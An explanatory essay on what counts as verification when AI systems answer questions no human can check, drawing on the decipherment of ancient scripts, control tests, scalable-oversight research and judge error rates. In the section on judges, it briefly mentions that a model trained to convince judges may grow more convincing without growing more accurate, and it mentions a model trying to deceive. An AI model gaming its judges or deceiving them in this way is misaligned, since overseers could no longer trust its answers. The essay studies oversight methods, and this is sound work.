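# What counts as verification when AI answers questions no human can check: lessons from the decipherment of ancient scripts

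## What does it mean that no human can check an answer?

Verification means establishing that an answer is correct without simply trusting whoever gave it. The easiest way is to compare the answer with one already known to be correct, called the ground truth. A teacher marks an arithmetic test against an answer sheet, and a company that builds AI systems scores a new model on exam questions whose answers it already has. For some questions, nobody has the ground truth. AI systems now answer such questions, and people have to decide which answers to believe.

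Scholars of ancient writing have faced the same problem. When Jean-François Champollion proposed readings of Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, no living person could read the script and check them. Since then, decipherers and their critics have developed tests that help distinguish a true reading from a persuasive false one.

### Four situations

People who say that nobody can check an answer may mean different things. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published that September, gives the two factors of a 270-digit number, which were found with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The search took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the result takes one multiplication. A reader can check the last three digits on paper. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product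 is 449,391, and the 270-digit number also ends in 391.

Other answers come with a check that a machine can run but no person could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines written for Lean, a proof checker that mechanically confirms that every step of a formal proof follows. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) described it as almost unreadable. Mathematicians who accept the proof rely on the checkers and on their own reading of the short statement it proves.

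People can check some answers only later. If an AI system predicts that a new compound will shrink a tumour, or that a river will flood in April, nobody can check the prediction on the day it is made. Researchers can test the compound in a clinical trial, and people can see in April whether the river floods. But people may need to act before the result comes in, and a system that produces thousands of predictions will produce more than any laboratory can test.

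For the remaining answers, people can only judge how plausible they are. On November 24, 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that work with Claude had made readable nearly two thirds of the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) lists the obstacles: a typical inscription has about five signs, nobody knows what language the Indus people spoke, and no parallel text in a known language survives. Other researchers soon disputed the claim, and there are no known correct readings to check it against. Even the $1 million prize that Indian officials have offered for a decipherment depends on the solution satisfying archaeologists.

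An answer can move from one of these situations to another. A newly excavated long inscription could test a reading that had been merely plausible, and a mathematician who rewrites an argument in Lean lets a program check what colleagues used to judge. Much formal research on supervising AI, however, deals with questions whose answers some procedure can certify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a system claims that a logical formula can be true and supplies values that make it true, and a person checks the claim by plugging them in. The same paper argues that AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in learning facts about the universe that people have not learned. Such facts may come without a way to certify them.

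### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the phrase in an earlier sense, for a shortage of time to check a system's work. Suppose that designers want a cleaning robot whose work would please someone who had inspected the office for a few hours. Such an inspector could tell whether the office was clean, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The designers therefore rely on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to remove visible dirt and neglect the rest of the cleaning.

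*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The supervisor then lacks ability as well as time, so extra hours may not help. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) states the aim more concretely, as getting language models to give correct answers to "factual questions no human could otherwise answer".

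Testing a method of this kind requires someone who has the right answers. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the model has more relevant knowledge than the participants but less than experts. The participants, who have no sure way of telling when they are right, try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Experts or an existing list of answers are used to score the results only at the end. In their trial, people questioned a chat model about specialised exam questions and about short stories that they had no time to read in full. With its help they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. (The researchers left out one participant in each group who had outperformed the model without help.) When no expert has the answer, this final scoring is impossible,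 and confidence in the method has to rest on its record with questions whose answers were known.

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. By the end of 2026 AI systems had produced results in mathematics that no person had reached, and they were doing research on AI itself. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, and that it trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers intend. Lean can confirm the proof, but no program can confirm in the same way that the training reduced those failures. The evidence for that is scores on public benchmarks, which are only indirect evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) warns that as tasks grow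 more complex, people may lose the ability to verify outputs efficiently. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### How a decipherment works

A script is a system of written signs, as distinct from the language it records. Ferrara and Tamburini (2022), in *Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts*, point out that people wrote ancient Greek first in Linear B, a script of the second millennium BC, then in a separate script on Cyprus and finally in the Greek alphabet, while the Roman alphabet is used for many languages. The script, the language or both may be unknown. The scripts of Ugaritic and Old Persian were unknown, but scholars could recognise the languages once they had worked out the sounds of the signs. Scholars could read the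 script used for Sumerian and Hittite but did not know the languages, and they succeeded because many Akkadian inscriptions used the same signs. Ferrara and Tamburini call the task nearly impossible when both are unknown. Linear B looked like such a case until Michael Ventris found in 1952 that its language was an early form of Greek.

A decipherer starts with the corpus, all the surviving texts in a script, and sorts its marks into a list of distinct signs. The length of the list suggests what kind of script it is. A language has a few dozen sounds, more syllables and thousands of words, so a script with one sign per sound needs the fewest signs. Robinson (2002), in *Silent letters from the past*, gives 20 to 40 signs for alphabets and 40 to 90 for syllabaries, in which each sign stands for a syllable. Scripts that combine syllable signs with signs for whole words have hundreds. The decipherers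 of Ugaritic counted only 30 signs and quickly concluded that the script could not work like Babylonian cuneiform, which it superficially resembles. These ranges are rough (Ferrara and Tamburini allow for many hundreds of signs in some syllabaries), and the count depends on knowing when two shapes are variants of one sign. In rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, many signs look so alike that specialists have not agreed on a list.

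After the count, decipherers look for patterns in which signs tend to begin words and which endings alternate. Without giving any sign a sound, Alice Kober used such patterns to show that words in Linear B changed their endings according to grammar. Ventris could then experiment with a key, which is the list of sound or meaning values that a decipherer assigns to the signs, with the spelling rules for using them. A decipherment is a key, together with the language it yields, that lets people read texts in an unknown script. Ventris started with local place names, since such names change little over the centuries. In a passage that Robinson quotes, he asked for a decisive check before anybody accepted the result, preferably on fresh material, to rule out "fantasy, coincidence or circular reasoning".

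A bilingual, a text written in both an unknown script or language and a known one, can make decipherment much faster. Its most useful contents are usually names, because a scribe translates ordinary words but spells a foreign name by its sound. If a king's name appears at certain places in the known half, the decipherer looks for a group of signs at corresponding places in the unknown half, and the match gives a sound for each sign in the group. Thomas Young made early progress on the Rosetta Stone using the names inside cartouches, the oval rings that Egyptian scribes drew around royal names, and Champollion built on his work. A bilingual is the closest thing decipherers have to a ground truth, but it covers only its own text, and Ferrara and Tamburini caution that the two halves often do not correspond word for word.

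### Reading aloud without understanding

Etruscan, spoken in central Italy until the Romans absorbed its speakers, is the standard example of a language that scholars can pronounce but mostly cannot translate. Scholars largely know how the letters sounded because the Etruscans took their alphabet from the Greeks. But the language has no well-understood relative from which scholars could work out the meanings of words.

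Having many inscriptions has not solved the problem. Robinson puts the total at some 13,000, many of them fragments. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *How to Read Etruscan*, which uses a lower total, estimates that about 90 percent are epitaphs. Epitaphs repeat the same formulas, so specialists read them well. They know that *clan* means son, *puia* wife and *lupuce* died, and they can translate an entire inscription that names a dead woman, her parents, her husband and his father, and gives her age as 36. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, scholars know the Etruscan names of the gods, such as Tinia for Zeus and Turan for Aphrodite, only because artists wrote them beside the figures in mythological scenes. Nearly 30 epitaphs are written in both Etruscan and Latin, but they give only the name of the deceased in both languages, which adds little vocabulary.

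Scholars understand much less of the Etruscan texts that aren't funerary. Archaeology's *Etruscan Code Uncracked* (2016) described a stone slab from a temple at Poggio Colla, near Florence, with at least 70 legible letters and rows of dots between the words. The classicist Rex Wallace could make out individual words, but apart from *ki*, "three", most were not in the known vocabulary, and he could not say what they meant or even what type of text it was.

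Whether Etruscan counts as deciphered depends on the definition. Robinson lists it as undeciphered. The Biblical Archaeology Society replies, in effect, that a script people can read needs no decipherment, and Ferrara and Tamburini reserve the word for work that also recovers the structure of the language. The three hardly disagree about the facts. In *Lost languages*, Robinson prefers to speak of degrees of decipherment. Trained Egyptologists agree on the meaning of virtually every word of a hieroglyphic text, most Maya specialists accept that as much as 85 percent of the inscriptions can be understood, and no reading of the Indus signs satisfies most experts. Verification of an AI answer can also be partial. Lean's checkers established that Alpöge's proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to find out what new ideas it contains.

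### Why decipherment is a useful comparison

Decipherment mainly resembles the AI case in that nobody had the answer when a solution appeared. Many solutions were wrong, and able people believed them. Before his breakthrough, Champollion shared the prevailing view that hieroglyphs recorded ideas, not sounds. Dozens of people, including a few classical scholars, have claimed to read the Phaistos disc, a unique object from Crete with 242 characters. Robinson considers deciphering it hopeless unless more of the script turns up. He also observes that a person who has deciphered one script sometimes becomes a crank about the next, so a good record doesn't guarantee that a new solution is right.

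The history of decipherment is valuable because later evidence showed whether many of the claims were right. Excavators kept finding texts, and other scholars could try a proposed key on them. For Robinson, the most useful criterion is that a key gives consistent readings of new samples, preferably when someone other than its inventor applies it. By that standard he accepts the decipherments of Egyptian hieroglyphs, Babylonian cuneiform, Linear B, the Maya glyphs and the Luvian hieroglyphs of Anatolia. Decipherment therefore offers a set of claims that people first had to judge without a ground truth and whose outcome scholars now know, and research on AI oversight has few such cases.

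Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has suggested more broadly that scalable oversight should learn from how people have reached truths that nobody could yet verify. His examples include experiments and practical results, peer judgement, researchers who work on a problem for years in good faith and share what they find, and markets, which reward people for being right early. He trusts peer judgement least, because whole disciplines have drifted towards results that impress reviewers, and he puts AI debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, in the same class. Others objected that science depends heavily on the honesty of the people in it, and asked which methods would remain for a subject such as philosophy, where experiments and markets hardly apply. Decipherment falls somewhere between philosophy and the laboratory sciences, because no experiment can bring back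 a native reader of Linear B, but excavations can turn up tablets Ventris never saw, on which to test his decipherment.

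## Does a reading that makes sense prove anything?

In Siva Raj's reading of the Indus inscriptions, the seals carry names and titles in Tamil. This makes sense, since names and titles are believable things to find on a small stone stamp. How much that should count in the reading's favour depends on how easily the same method would have produced sensible readings from signs that record no language, or in a language that nobody in the Indus cities spoke. To find out, an investigator can run a control test, which applies the same method to material where it ought to fail and checks whether it does.

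### Tamil, then Japanese

Raj told National Geographic that he first asked Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that nobody could do so without something like the Rosetta Stone, and Raj answered that Linear B had been deciphered without one. The resulting paper assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. It describes the signs on each seal as following a pattern of opener, middle, count and closer. Claude worked out what each sign seemed to depict (a fish, for example) and turned the picture into a word in Old Tamil, in Sanskrit and in Munda, a group of languages spoken in eastern and central India. It then judged which language's proper names best fitted the seals. Raj reports that Tamil fitted best, and that the key covers 150 signs, which make up 86 percent of the legible ones.

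As a control, Raj and his collaborators scrambled the signs in the seals and tried each language again, reasoning that if the scrambled seals gave no readings, the pattern in the real ones was genuine. This is a sensible way to test whether the order of the signs matters, but a poor way to test whether they record Tamil. Scrambling destroys the arrangement of any system that has openers and closers, including one whose signs stand for gods or guilds and have no sounds. The comparison with other languages does bear on Tamil, but the study used only two. If all three languages were wrong and equally easy to fit, Tamil would still have had a one-in-three chance of coming first.

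Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that users could get the result they wanted by picking names that are easy to draw. Garlapati ran Japanese through the same code and found that the same seal could be "read" in Japanese too. Nobody in the dispute proposes that the Indus people spoke Japanese, so the method should have failed here. Getting a reading from the code is therefore not, by itself, a reason to believe it.

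The rerun doesn't show that Tamil is wrong. A loose method can still find the right language, and Tamil may have fitted many more seals than Japanese did. Garlapati may also have chosen Japanese names to suit the pictures. If so, his result shows what a determined user can get the code to produce, but is weaker evidence of what it does with an ordinary list of names.

Comparing Tamil's scores with those of other languages would settle most of this. People who had not seen the seals could draw up equally long lists of names for Tamil and, for example, 19 unrelated languages, then run every list through the code under the same rules. For each language, they would measure what share of the real seals they could read, and do the same for scrambled seals and for seals not used to build the key. If Tamil only ranked in the upper half, the method would not support the reading. If Tamil ranked first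 of 20, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 20, and a wide gap between Tamil and the runner-up would be better evidence than the rank.

### Readable texts with no language in them

A still stricter control would be a large set of short inscriptions that resemble the Indus ones and are known to record no language. No excavation can provide that, so Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, invented one. A program called SIGIL generated 3,000 texts for a fictional state, averaging 4.6 signs each and using 419 different signs in total. Every text has a meaning. For example, one records that a potter under the patronage of a god named Tortoise-Flood may draw one measure of grain. It consists of signs for the god, the potters' guild and grain, followed by a tally of one and a closing seal mark. But no sign stands for a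 sound or a word, so the texts can't be read aloud in any language.

Raghavendra then tried to decipher the texts as English, Sanskrit and Tamil. The program followed the approach that yajnadevam (2024) had used in *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* to read the Indus signs as Sanskrit. It gave each sign one letter but let several signs share a letter, which was unavoidable in English because there were 419 signs and only 26 letters. It started with short inscriptions and those that repeat a sign, since few words fit a pattern like the one in *eel*, and used them to narrow down the possible letters. Then it adjusted the letter assignments to make as many texts as possible readable. A text counted as readable if its letters divided completely into dictionary words. The program had no information about what the texts meant.

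| Share of texts readable | Key fitted to all texts | New key, held-out texts | Random keys | Fitted key, scrambled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 74.23% | 6.50% | 72.30% |
| Sanskrit | 88.13% | 61.01% | 5.77% | 86.03% |
| Tamil | 67.73% | 44.05% | 9.48% | 47.27% |

An enthusiast for any of the three languages could have announced the figure for the fitted key as a decipherment, and comparing it with random keys would not have exposed the mistake. A key fitted to a set of texts will beat a random key whatever the texts record, so the rise from 6 percent to 88 percent shows only that the search found a key that fits the texts.

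Held-out texts are texts that were not used to build the key. To get them, Raghavendra fitted a new key to 70 percent of the corpus and tried it on 454 other inscriptions, keeping identical inscriptions together so that none appeared in both sets. Readability fell in every language, most of all in Sanskrit and Tamil. The fall in Sanskrit is less reassuring than it looks, because the new key made only 66 percent of its own training texts readable, and the figure for unseen texts was just five points lower. The same common signs appear throughout the corpus, so once a search has given them letters that combine easily, they combine easily in unseen texts too.

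In the control, Raj was looking for a reading that gets worse when the signs are scrambled. With the key held fixed, scrambling the order of signs within each text barely affected the Sanskrit score, because a handful of common letters will form short Sanskrit words in almost any order, but it lowered the Tamil score by 20 points. A reading can therefore get worse when the signs are scrambled even though the original signs record nothing anyone said.

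Raghavendra also ran a looser Sanskrit version, closer to what yajnadevam allowed. Related sounds could share a sign, the vowel *a* could go unwritten, and the program could add grammatical endings by rule, which expanded the dictionary from about 165,000 forms to more than 2.6 million. Readability rose to 97.10 percent, and to 93.17 percent on held-out texts. With random keys, chosen without any search, 27.87 percent of the texts were now readable. In a separate run, Raghavendra kept one key fixed and added these freedoms one at a time. Readability rose from 85.73 to 97.27 percent, and about half of the gain came from the unwritten *a*.

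Several keys can each make most of a corpus readable while disagreeing on most of the sign values. Raghavendra refitted the looser Sanskrit key six times, each time to a different resampling of the training texts. All six keys made more than 93.5 percent of the corpus readable, but pairs of keys agreed on average on only 9.30 percent of the sign values. Agreement was 34 percent for signs that occur at least 20 times, and below the one in 49 expected from guessing for signs that occur once or twice. If a corpus is in Sanskrit and the method works, keys fitted to different parts of it should converge, at least on the common signs. Checking whether they do takes little work and doesn't require knowing the correct reading.

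The results from this one invented system have limits. Raghavendra had to fill in many steps missing from yajnadevam's published code, and calls the result a reconstruction rather than a replication. The percentages also don't carry over to Raj, whose key assigns whole words to signs based on what they depict. A matching control for Raj would need invented signs with recognisable pictures. The results show that a figure such as 88 percent can come from nothing more than short texts, a big dictionary and a good search, but they don't show what the real Indus signs record.

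### A Sanskrit reading and a Sanskrit parser

Raj's attempt was one of many. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who has studied the Indus signs since the 2000s, gets emails every week from people who are sure they have solved the script, according to the Saudi Gazette. yajnadevam puts the number of earlier attempts at more than 100. With so many people trying, somebody will come up with a reading that looks striking, and the public will hear about that one.

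yajnadevam treats the inscriptions as a cryptogram, a message in a known language written in unknown signs, and claims to read every one of them as grammatically correct Sanskrit of the period after the Vedas, the oldest Sanskrit texts. The paper translates more than 500. It explains away most of the several hundred signs as variants or combinations of a much smaller set. Signs for plain consonants may also serve for breathy ones (*k* for *kh*), the various *s* sounds share signs, and so do some vowels. yajnadevam does count these freedoms, as the equivalent of 37 extra signs, and argues that the readings still run well past the unicity distance, the length of text beyond which only one key is expected to give a sensible reading. Sinha and Ashraf (2025) object to the first step in readings of this type, which they think go to absurd lengths to turn hundreds of distinct signs into a few dozen.

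The paper contains a good control test, but applies it to other people's method. Some earlier decipherers had given Indus signs the sounds of similar-looking signs in other scripts. To show the flaw in this, yajnadevam does the same to the Latin alphabet, whose sounds are known. The Cherokee letter shaped like a W has the sound *la*, and a letter shaped like P in Inuktitut, an Arctic language, has the sound *ki*. Anyone who used those sounds would misread text in the Latin alphabet.

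yajnadevam also tried Tamil and reports that it failed. Inscriptions with a doubled sign matched only four Tamil words, such as *māmā* and *tātā*, and those with a sign three times in a row matched none. In Sanskrit, though, the paper gets round the triple signs with verb forms like *jajaja*, "I fought", and *lalala*, "I enjoyed". Whether a Tamil specialist with the same determination could have found a way round is hard to know. A comparison between languages is only fair if each of them gets the same dictionary size, the same spelling freedoms and the same ingenuity, and here the favoured language had the benefit of an author who believed in it.

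Sebastian Nehrdich, who works on computer analysis of Sanskrit, tested the reading with a Sanskrit parser in *Most recent iteration of the same claim* (2025), an email to a list for scholars of India. If the reading was Sanskrit, the parser should have been able to handle it. A parser works out which word in a sentence depends on which and draws the result as a tree. Nehrdich counted how many trees were malformed, for instance because they had more than one root or contained a loop. Passages from three genuine sources, the Chāndogya Upaniṣad, the Śatapatha Brāhmaṇa and versions of the Atharvaveda, gave error rates below 10 percent. yajnadevam's Sanskrit gave a very high rate, close to that of random German passages and higher than that of Latin.

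This test checks whether the words form sentences, which dictionary matching does not. Nehrdich complained as a reader that the words were Sanskrit but their choice and combination were very strange. The controls also help, because the genuine texts show that the parser can pass real Sanskrit and the German shows what failure looks like.

Nehrdich acknowledged the test's weaknesses. It took one evening, an error rate of nearly 10 percent on real Sanskrit suggests an imperfect set-up, and Nehrdich did not consider it thorough enough to publish. The genuine texts are also continuous prose and verse, while a seal might carry only a name and a title, and a list of valid Sanskrit names could confuse a parser built for sentences. Real Sanskrit seal legends from later centuries would make a fairer comparison. However, yajnadevam cannot easily defend the readings as lists of names after claiming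 they were grammatical Sanskrit and criticising rivals for reading the inscriptions as bare names.

### Do the Indus signs record a language at all?

Both readings assume that the Indus signs are writing. In 2004, Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they are not. They said that the inscriptions are too short and lack the long stock phrases that recur in other ancient writing. They also said that too many signs occur only once, and that the signs are distributed more like emblems, similar to coats of arms. If they are right, every decipherment of the Indus script has assigned words to signs that don't record language.

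Rao and colleagues replied in 2009 by measuring the conditional entropy of the Indus signs, which is the average uncertainty about the next sign given the current one. If p(b|a) is the chance that sign b follows sign a, the uncertainty after a is −Σ p(b|a) log p(b|a), summed over every b. The conditional entropy is the average of this over all signs a, weighted by how often each occurs. It is zero if the order of signs is fixed, and the natural logarithm of 400, about 6, if each sign is drawn at random from 400 equally common ones. Languages fall in between, because grammar and spelling restrict which signs can follow without fully determining them. The Indus signs also fell in between.

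Critics objected to the choice of controls. Nobody had suggested that the Indus signs were totally rigid or totally random, so ruling out those two possibilities did not rule out the serious alternatives. Sproat showed that drawing signs independently, but some much more often than others, also produces a result between the two extremes. Raghavendra confirmed this with SIGIL, which scored 3.61, between English letters at 2.42 and English words at 3.92.

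Other measures have done no better. One classifier, which its inventors had used to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts in early medieval Scotland were a written language, classifies both SIGIL and sequences of dice rolls as syllabic writing. In 2014 Sproat proposed a different measure, based on how often a repeated sign comes directly after itself. The Indus signs score 0.575 and SIGIL scores 0.646, both above the limit of 0.10, so neither counts as language under that rule. Rao and others contested the rule. Raghavendra catalogued 54 statistical methods from this debate, but only six had both reproducible data and a definite decision rule. All six classified SIGIL the same way as the Indus corpus. However, the six come from only three families of method, and Raghavendra built SIGIL with the published statistics in mind.

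That last fact doesn't weaken the case that such statistics can't prove that signs record a language, because a single counterexample is enough to show that. But it does matter when judging whether the statistics are evidence at all. Their weight as evidence is the probability of seeing them if the signs are language, divided by the probability of seeing them if the signs aren't. SIGIL shows that signs that aren't language can produce these statistics. Estimating how likely that is would require a representative collection of real and plausible non-languages, and Raghavendra found no study that had one.

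*How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (Nair, 2026) took a step in that direction, and its result fits the other side's view somewhat better. Ashish Nair wrote two generators, one imitating heraldic emblems and the other administrative records, and calibrated them with measurements from real systems such as totem poles, Pictish stones and the earliest Mesopotamian accounts. Nair then compared 100 artificial corpora of each kind with 1,916 Indus inscriptions on the features that Farmer, Sproat and Witzel had named. Neither generator matched the Indus inscriptions on every feature. The Indus corpus had 565 different three-sign phrases that appeared in more than one inscription, against an average of 310 for the emblems and 339 for the records. A third of the Indus signs occurred only once, compared with 10 percent for the emblems and 44 percent for the records.

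So the Indus signs repeat more than we would expect from the 2004 argument, at least compared with these two models. Nair claims no more than that. The models missed some of their own targets, and one with a different design might match the Indus signs. Even a clear difference from two invented non-languages would not show that the signs encode a language.

Specialists remain divided over the 2004 paper. In the email thread that Nehrdich had joined, the linguist Agnes Korn wrote that for her it settles the matter. Parpola (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, replied that all its points can be answered. Asko Parpola, who has worked on the script for decades, considers a complete decipherment impossible with the texts now available, even though he thinks its language was an early relative of Tamil and might be expected to welcome a Tamil reading. He offers interpretations of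 only about two dozen signs, verifiable "at least to some extent", while Raj's key has values for 150.

### Newbold's cipher and the Bible code

Controls have discredited readings that were far more famous in their day. In 1921 William Romaine Newbold, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, announced that he had read the Voynich manuscript, an illustrated book in an unknown script. He believed that the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon had written it and that the visible text was a decoy. Under magnification Newbold saw tiny strokes within the letters, which he took for an ancient Greek shorthand. He converted the strokes to letters and, after several more steps, rearranged these into Latin. According to the Latin, Bacon had a telescope that could show a spiral nebula and a microscope that could show living cells, centuries before anyone else had either. Some eminent scholars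 accepted Newbold's reading.

John Manly, a Chaucer scholar who had broken codes for the US Army in the First World War, showed in 1931 that the tiny strokes were cracks where thick ink had dried on rough vellum. Newbold's rearranging of the letters was just as damaging to his reading, because a long enough string of letters can form a great many Latin sentences, and the method gave no reason to prefer the ones he chose. He was by all accounts sincere, but he knew a good deal about Bacon, and the texts he found were the kind that someone with his knowledge would find. Radiocarbon dating later placed the vellum in the early fifteenth century, more than 100 years after Bacon's death.

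The Bible code is a closer parallel to modern claims because the researchers who reported it ran controls and published their statistics. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contained hidden information about famous rabbis who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter, and found that the rabbis' names tended to lie unusually close to the dates of their birth or death. When they shuffled the dates among the rabbis, nearly all the shuffled pairings showed less closeness than the true one, and they put the odds of a chance result at about one in 60,000. They also tried the same list on the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and found no such pattern.

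Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai replied in the same journal in 1999, focusing on the list. A medieval rabbi might be referred to by a personal name, a nickname, an acronym or the title of his best-known book, each with more than one spelling, and somebody had to decide which of these to include. McKay and his colleagues drew up another list by making similar choices that were about as defensible. The new list performed as impressively in *War and Peace* as the original had in Genesis, but it did nothing special in Genesis.

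Both sides, then, tested *War and Peace* and got opposite results. The first control used a list that had already been settled and changed only the book, so it could not detect any flexibility in how the list was made. McKay's control repeated the choosing as well. The same question applies to any reading that comes with a control, including Raj's: was there a fresh search for names and pictures to suit the scrambled seals, with as much effort as for the real ones, or were they only tested with a key made for the real ones?

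### How often do judges accept fluent wrong answers?

Language models are very good at producing answers that make sense. A person or another model judging such an answer is like someone reading a decipherment, and their approval's value as evidence depends on how often they also approve wrong answers. Training can make this worse, since a model rewarded for convincing its judges may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

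*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for measuring this: long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language, which experts had either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific error. One set contains 222 answers that language models wrote to medical exam questions, of which 62 are correct and 160 contain mistakes the models made unprompted. A practising clinician judged all 222 and identified the marked error in only 34.4 percent of the flawed answers. The best of the models tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier, identified it in 80.4 percent.

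A judge who misses the error in an answer may still reject the answer for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues report acceptance only through a combined score, which falls both when a judge accepts bad answers and when a judge rejects good ones. The clinician scored 0.548 out of 1 and the best model 0.937, while accepting every answer unread would have scored 0.437. Given these scores, the clinician accepted at most about 102 of the 160 flawed answers (64 percent), and the best model at most about eight (5 percent). The true figures could be much lower. A group of clinicians might well have done better than this one. On surgical questions, where judges assessed answers sentence by sentence, a majority vote of three clinicians identified about 85 percent of the errors.

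Judges did worst when a bad argument reached the right conclusion. In one set of programming problems, the arguments correctly stated whether the code worked but gave the wrong reasons. Human experts identified what was wrong with the reasoning 26.4 percent of the time and the best model 40.1 percent, though the experts disagreed with each other about what the errors were. Judges who only have to say "right" or "wrong" would score perfectly on such cases without understanding them, which is a reason to be cautious about any judge whose record consists only of correct verdicts.

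Anyone who relies on a judge can measure the judge's error rate in the same way, by mixing in answers known to be wrong and counting how many the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of the planted wrong ones. If half of the answers being judged are correct, 75 percent of those the judge accepts will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, as might happen with very hard questions, the figure drops to 25 percent. A test with too few planted answers can also miss errors, since a judge who rejects all 100 planted answers could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent.

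Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that the system really makes. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their collection, some of which people or models wrote on request, may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive. When no human can answer the question, nobody can be sure of recognising a subtle wrong answer well enough to plant it. One way round this, borrowed from SIGIL, is to show the judge, on separate occasions, arguments for two answers that cannot both be true, just as a corpus cannot be both English and Tamil. If the judge accepts both, at least one acceptance was a mistake, even if nobody knows which. The share of such pairs gives only a minimum error rate, because a judge who always falls for the same wrong answer would go undetected.

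## How much text rules out every other reading?

To defend a Sanskrit reading of the Indus signs, yajnadevam relied on the unicity distance, the length of text beyond which only one key should produce a meaningful reading. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) how to calculate this length for secret messages. It depends on how many keys a solver could try and how rarely a wrong key produces meaningful text.

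### Shannon's calculation

Suppose someone disguises an English message by replacing each letter with another, using the same substitutions throughout. A solver could try every possible key. The right key gives the message and most wrong keys give gibberish, but a few wrong keys might give English by accident.

In a simple substitution cipher, A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on, which makes 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Uncertainty about the key is easier to measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options, so a key chosen from 2ᵏ equally likely keys has k bits of uncertainty. For 26! equally likely keys, that is about 88.4 bits.

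The other quantity is redundancy. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. English carries much less, because a reader can often guess the next letter. If it carries 1.5 bits per letter, the remaining 3.2 bits are redundant, and only about one in 2^(3.2N) strings of N letters is sensible English. For ten letters, that is about one string in four billion.

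Multiplying the number of keys by this fraction gives the number of wrong keys that should produce English by accident:

expected false solutions ≈ 2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

Each extra letter divides the number by about nine. It falls to one when 3.2N equals 88.4, so N is about 28 letters. In general, the unicity distance is the uncertainty of the key in bits divided by the redundancy per sign.

At exactly 28 letters a solver should still expect one false solution, so a convincing claim needs a longer text. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, assumes slightly more redundancy, gets 25 letters, and adds a safety margin that brings the figure to 31. Shannon estimated about 30 letters, but he took the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20, when it is 26.6. With the correct value, his more cautious figure for redundancy gives 38 letters. The corrected figure still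 supports his rule of thumb that 50 letters usually have one solution and 15 have many.

All these figures assume that every key is equally likely, that the writer made no mistakes, that the solver knows the language and the type of cipher, and that wrong keys produce something like random letters. The textbook *Cryptography* adds that the estimate may be inaccurate for short texts.

Real ciphers do become ambiguous near the predicted length. The Playfair cipher replaces letters in pairs, using a 5 × 5 square of letters. Its key has about 79 bits, so its unicity distance is about 25 letters. In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm solved two challenge messages of 24 and 22 letters. Their usual statistical models did little to separate the intended message from other high-scoring ones. A language model several terabytes in size helped most, because a solver who knows more about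 which sentences people write can use more of the redundancy.

A very short text can rule out every other reading if there are few possible keys. Someone wrote *YB: YRFGRE* in the margin of an early copy of Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. Moving each letter 12 places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives *LO: LESTER*, or Lord Leicester. There are only 24 such shifts, and Shapiro puts the chance that any of them would produce a false reading at one in 458,000.

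### Scripts with more signs

Suppose a syllabary has 87 signs, about as many as Linear B, the language is known, and each sign stands for a different one of 87 known syllables. There are then 87! possible keys, and picking out the right one takes about 440 bits. If all signs were equally likely, each would carry 6.4 bits. Nobody can measure the redundancy of a text they cannot read, so it has to be assumed. If half of the 6.4 bits is redundant, or 3.2 bits per sign, the unicity distance is about 138 signs. If a quarter is redundant, it is about 275.

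A text of 138 signs might have only one sensible reading and still leave much of the key undetermined. Some of the 87 signs would not appear in it, and others would appear once, in a word that might make sense with several values for that sign.

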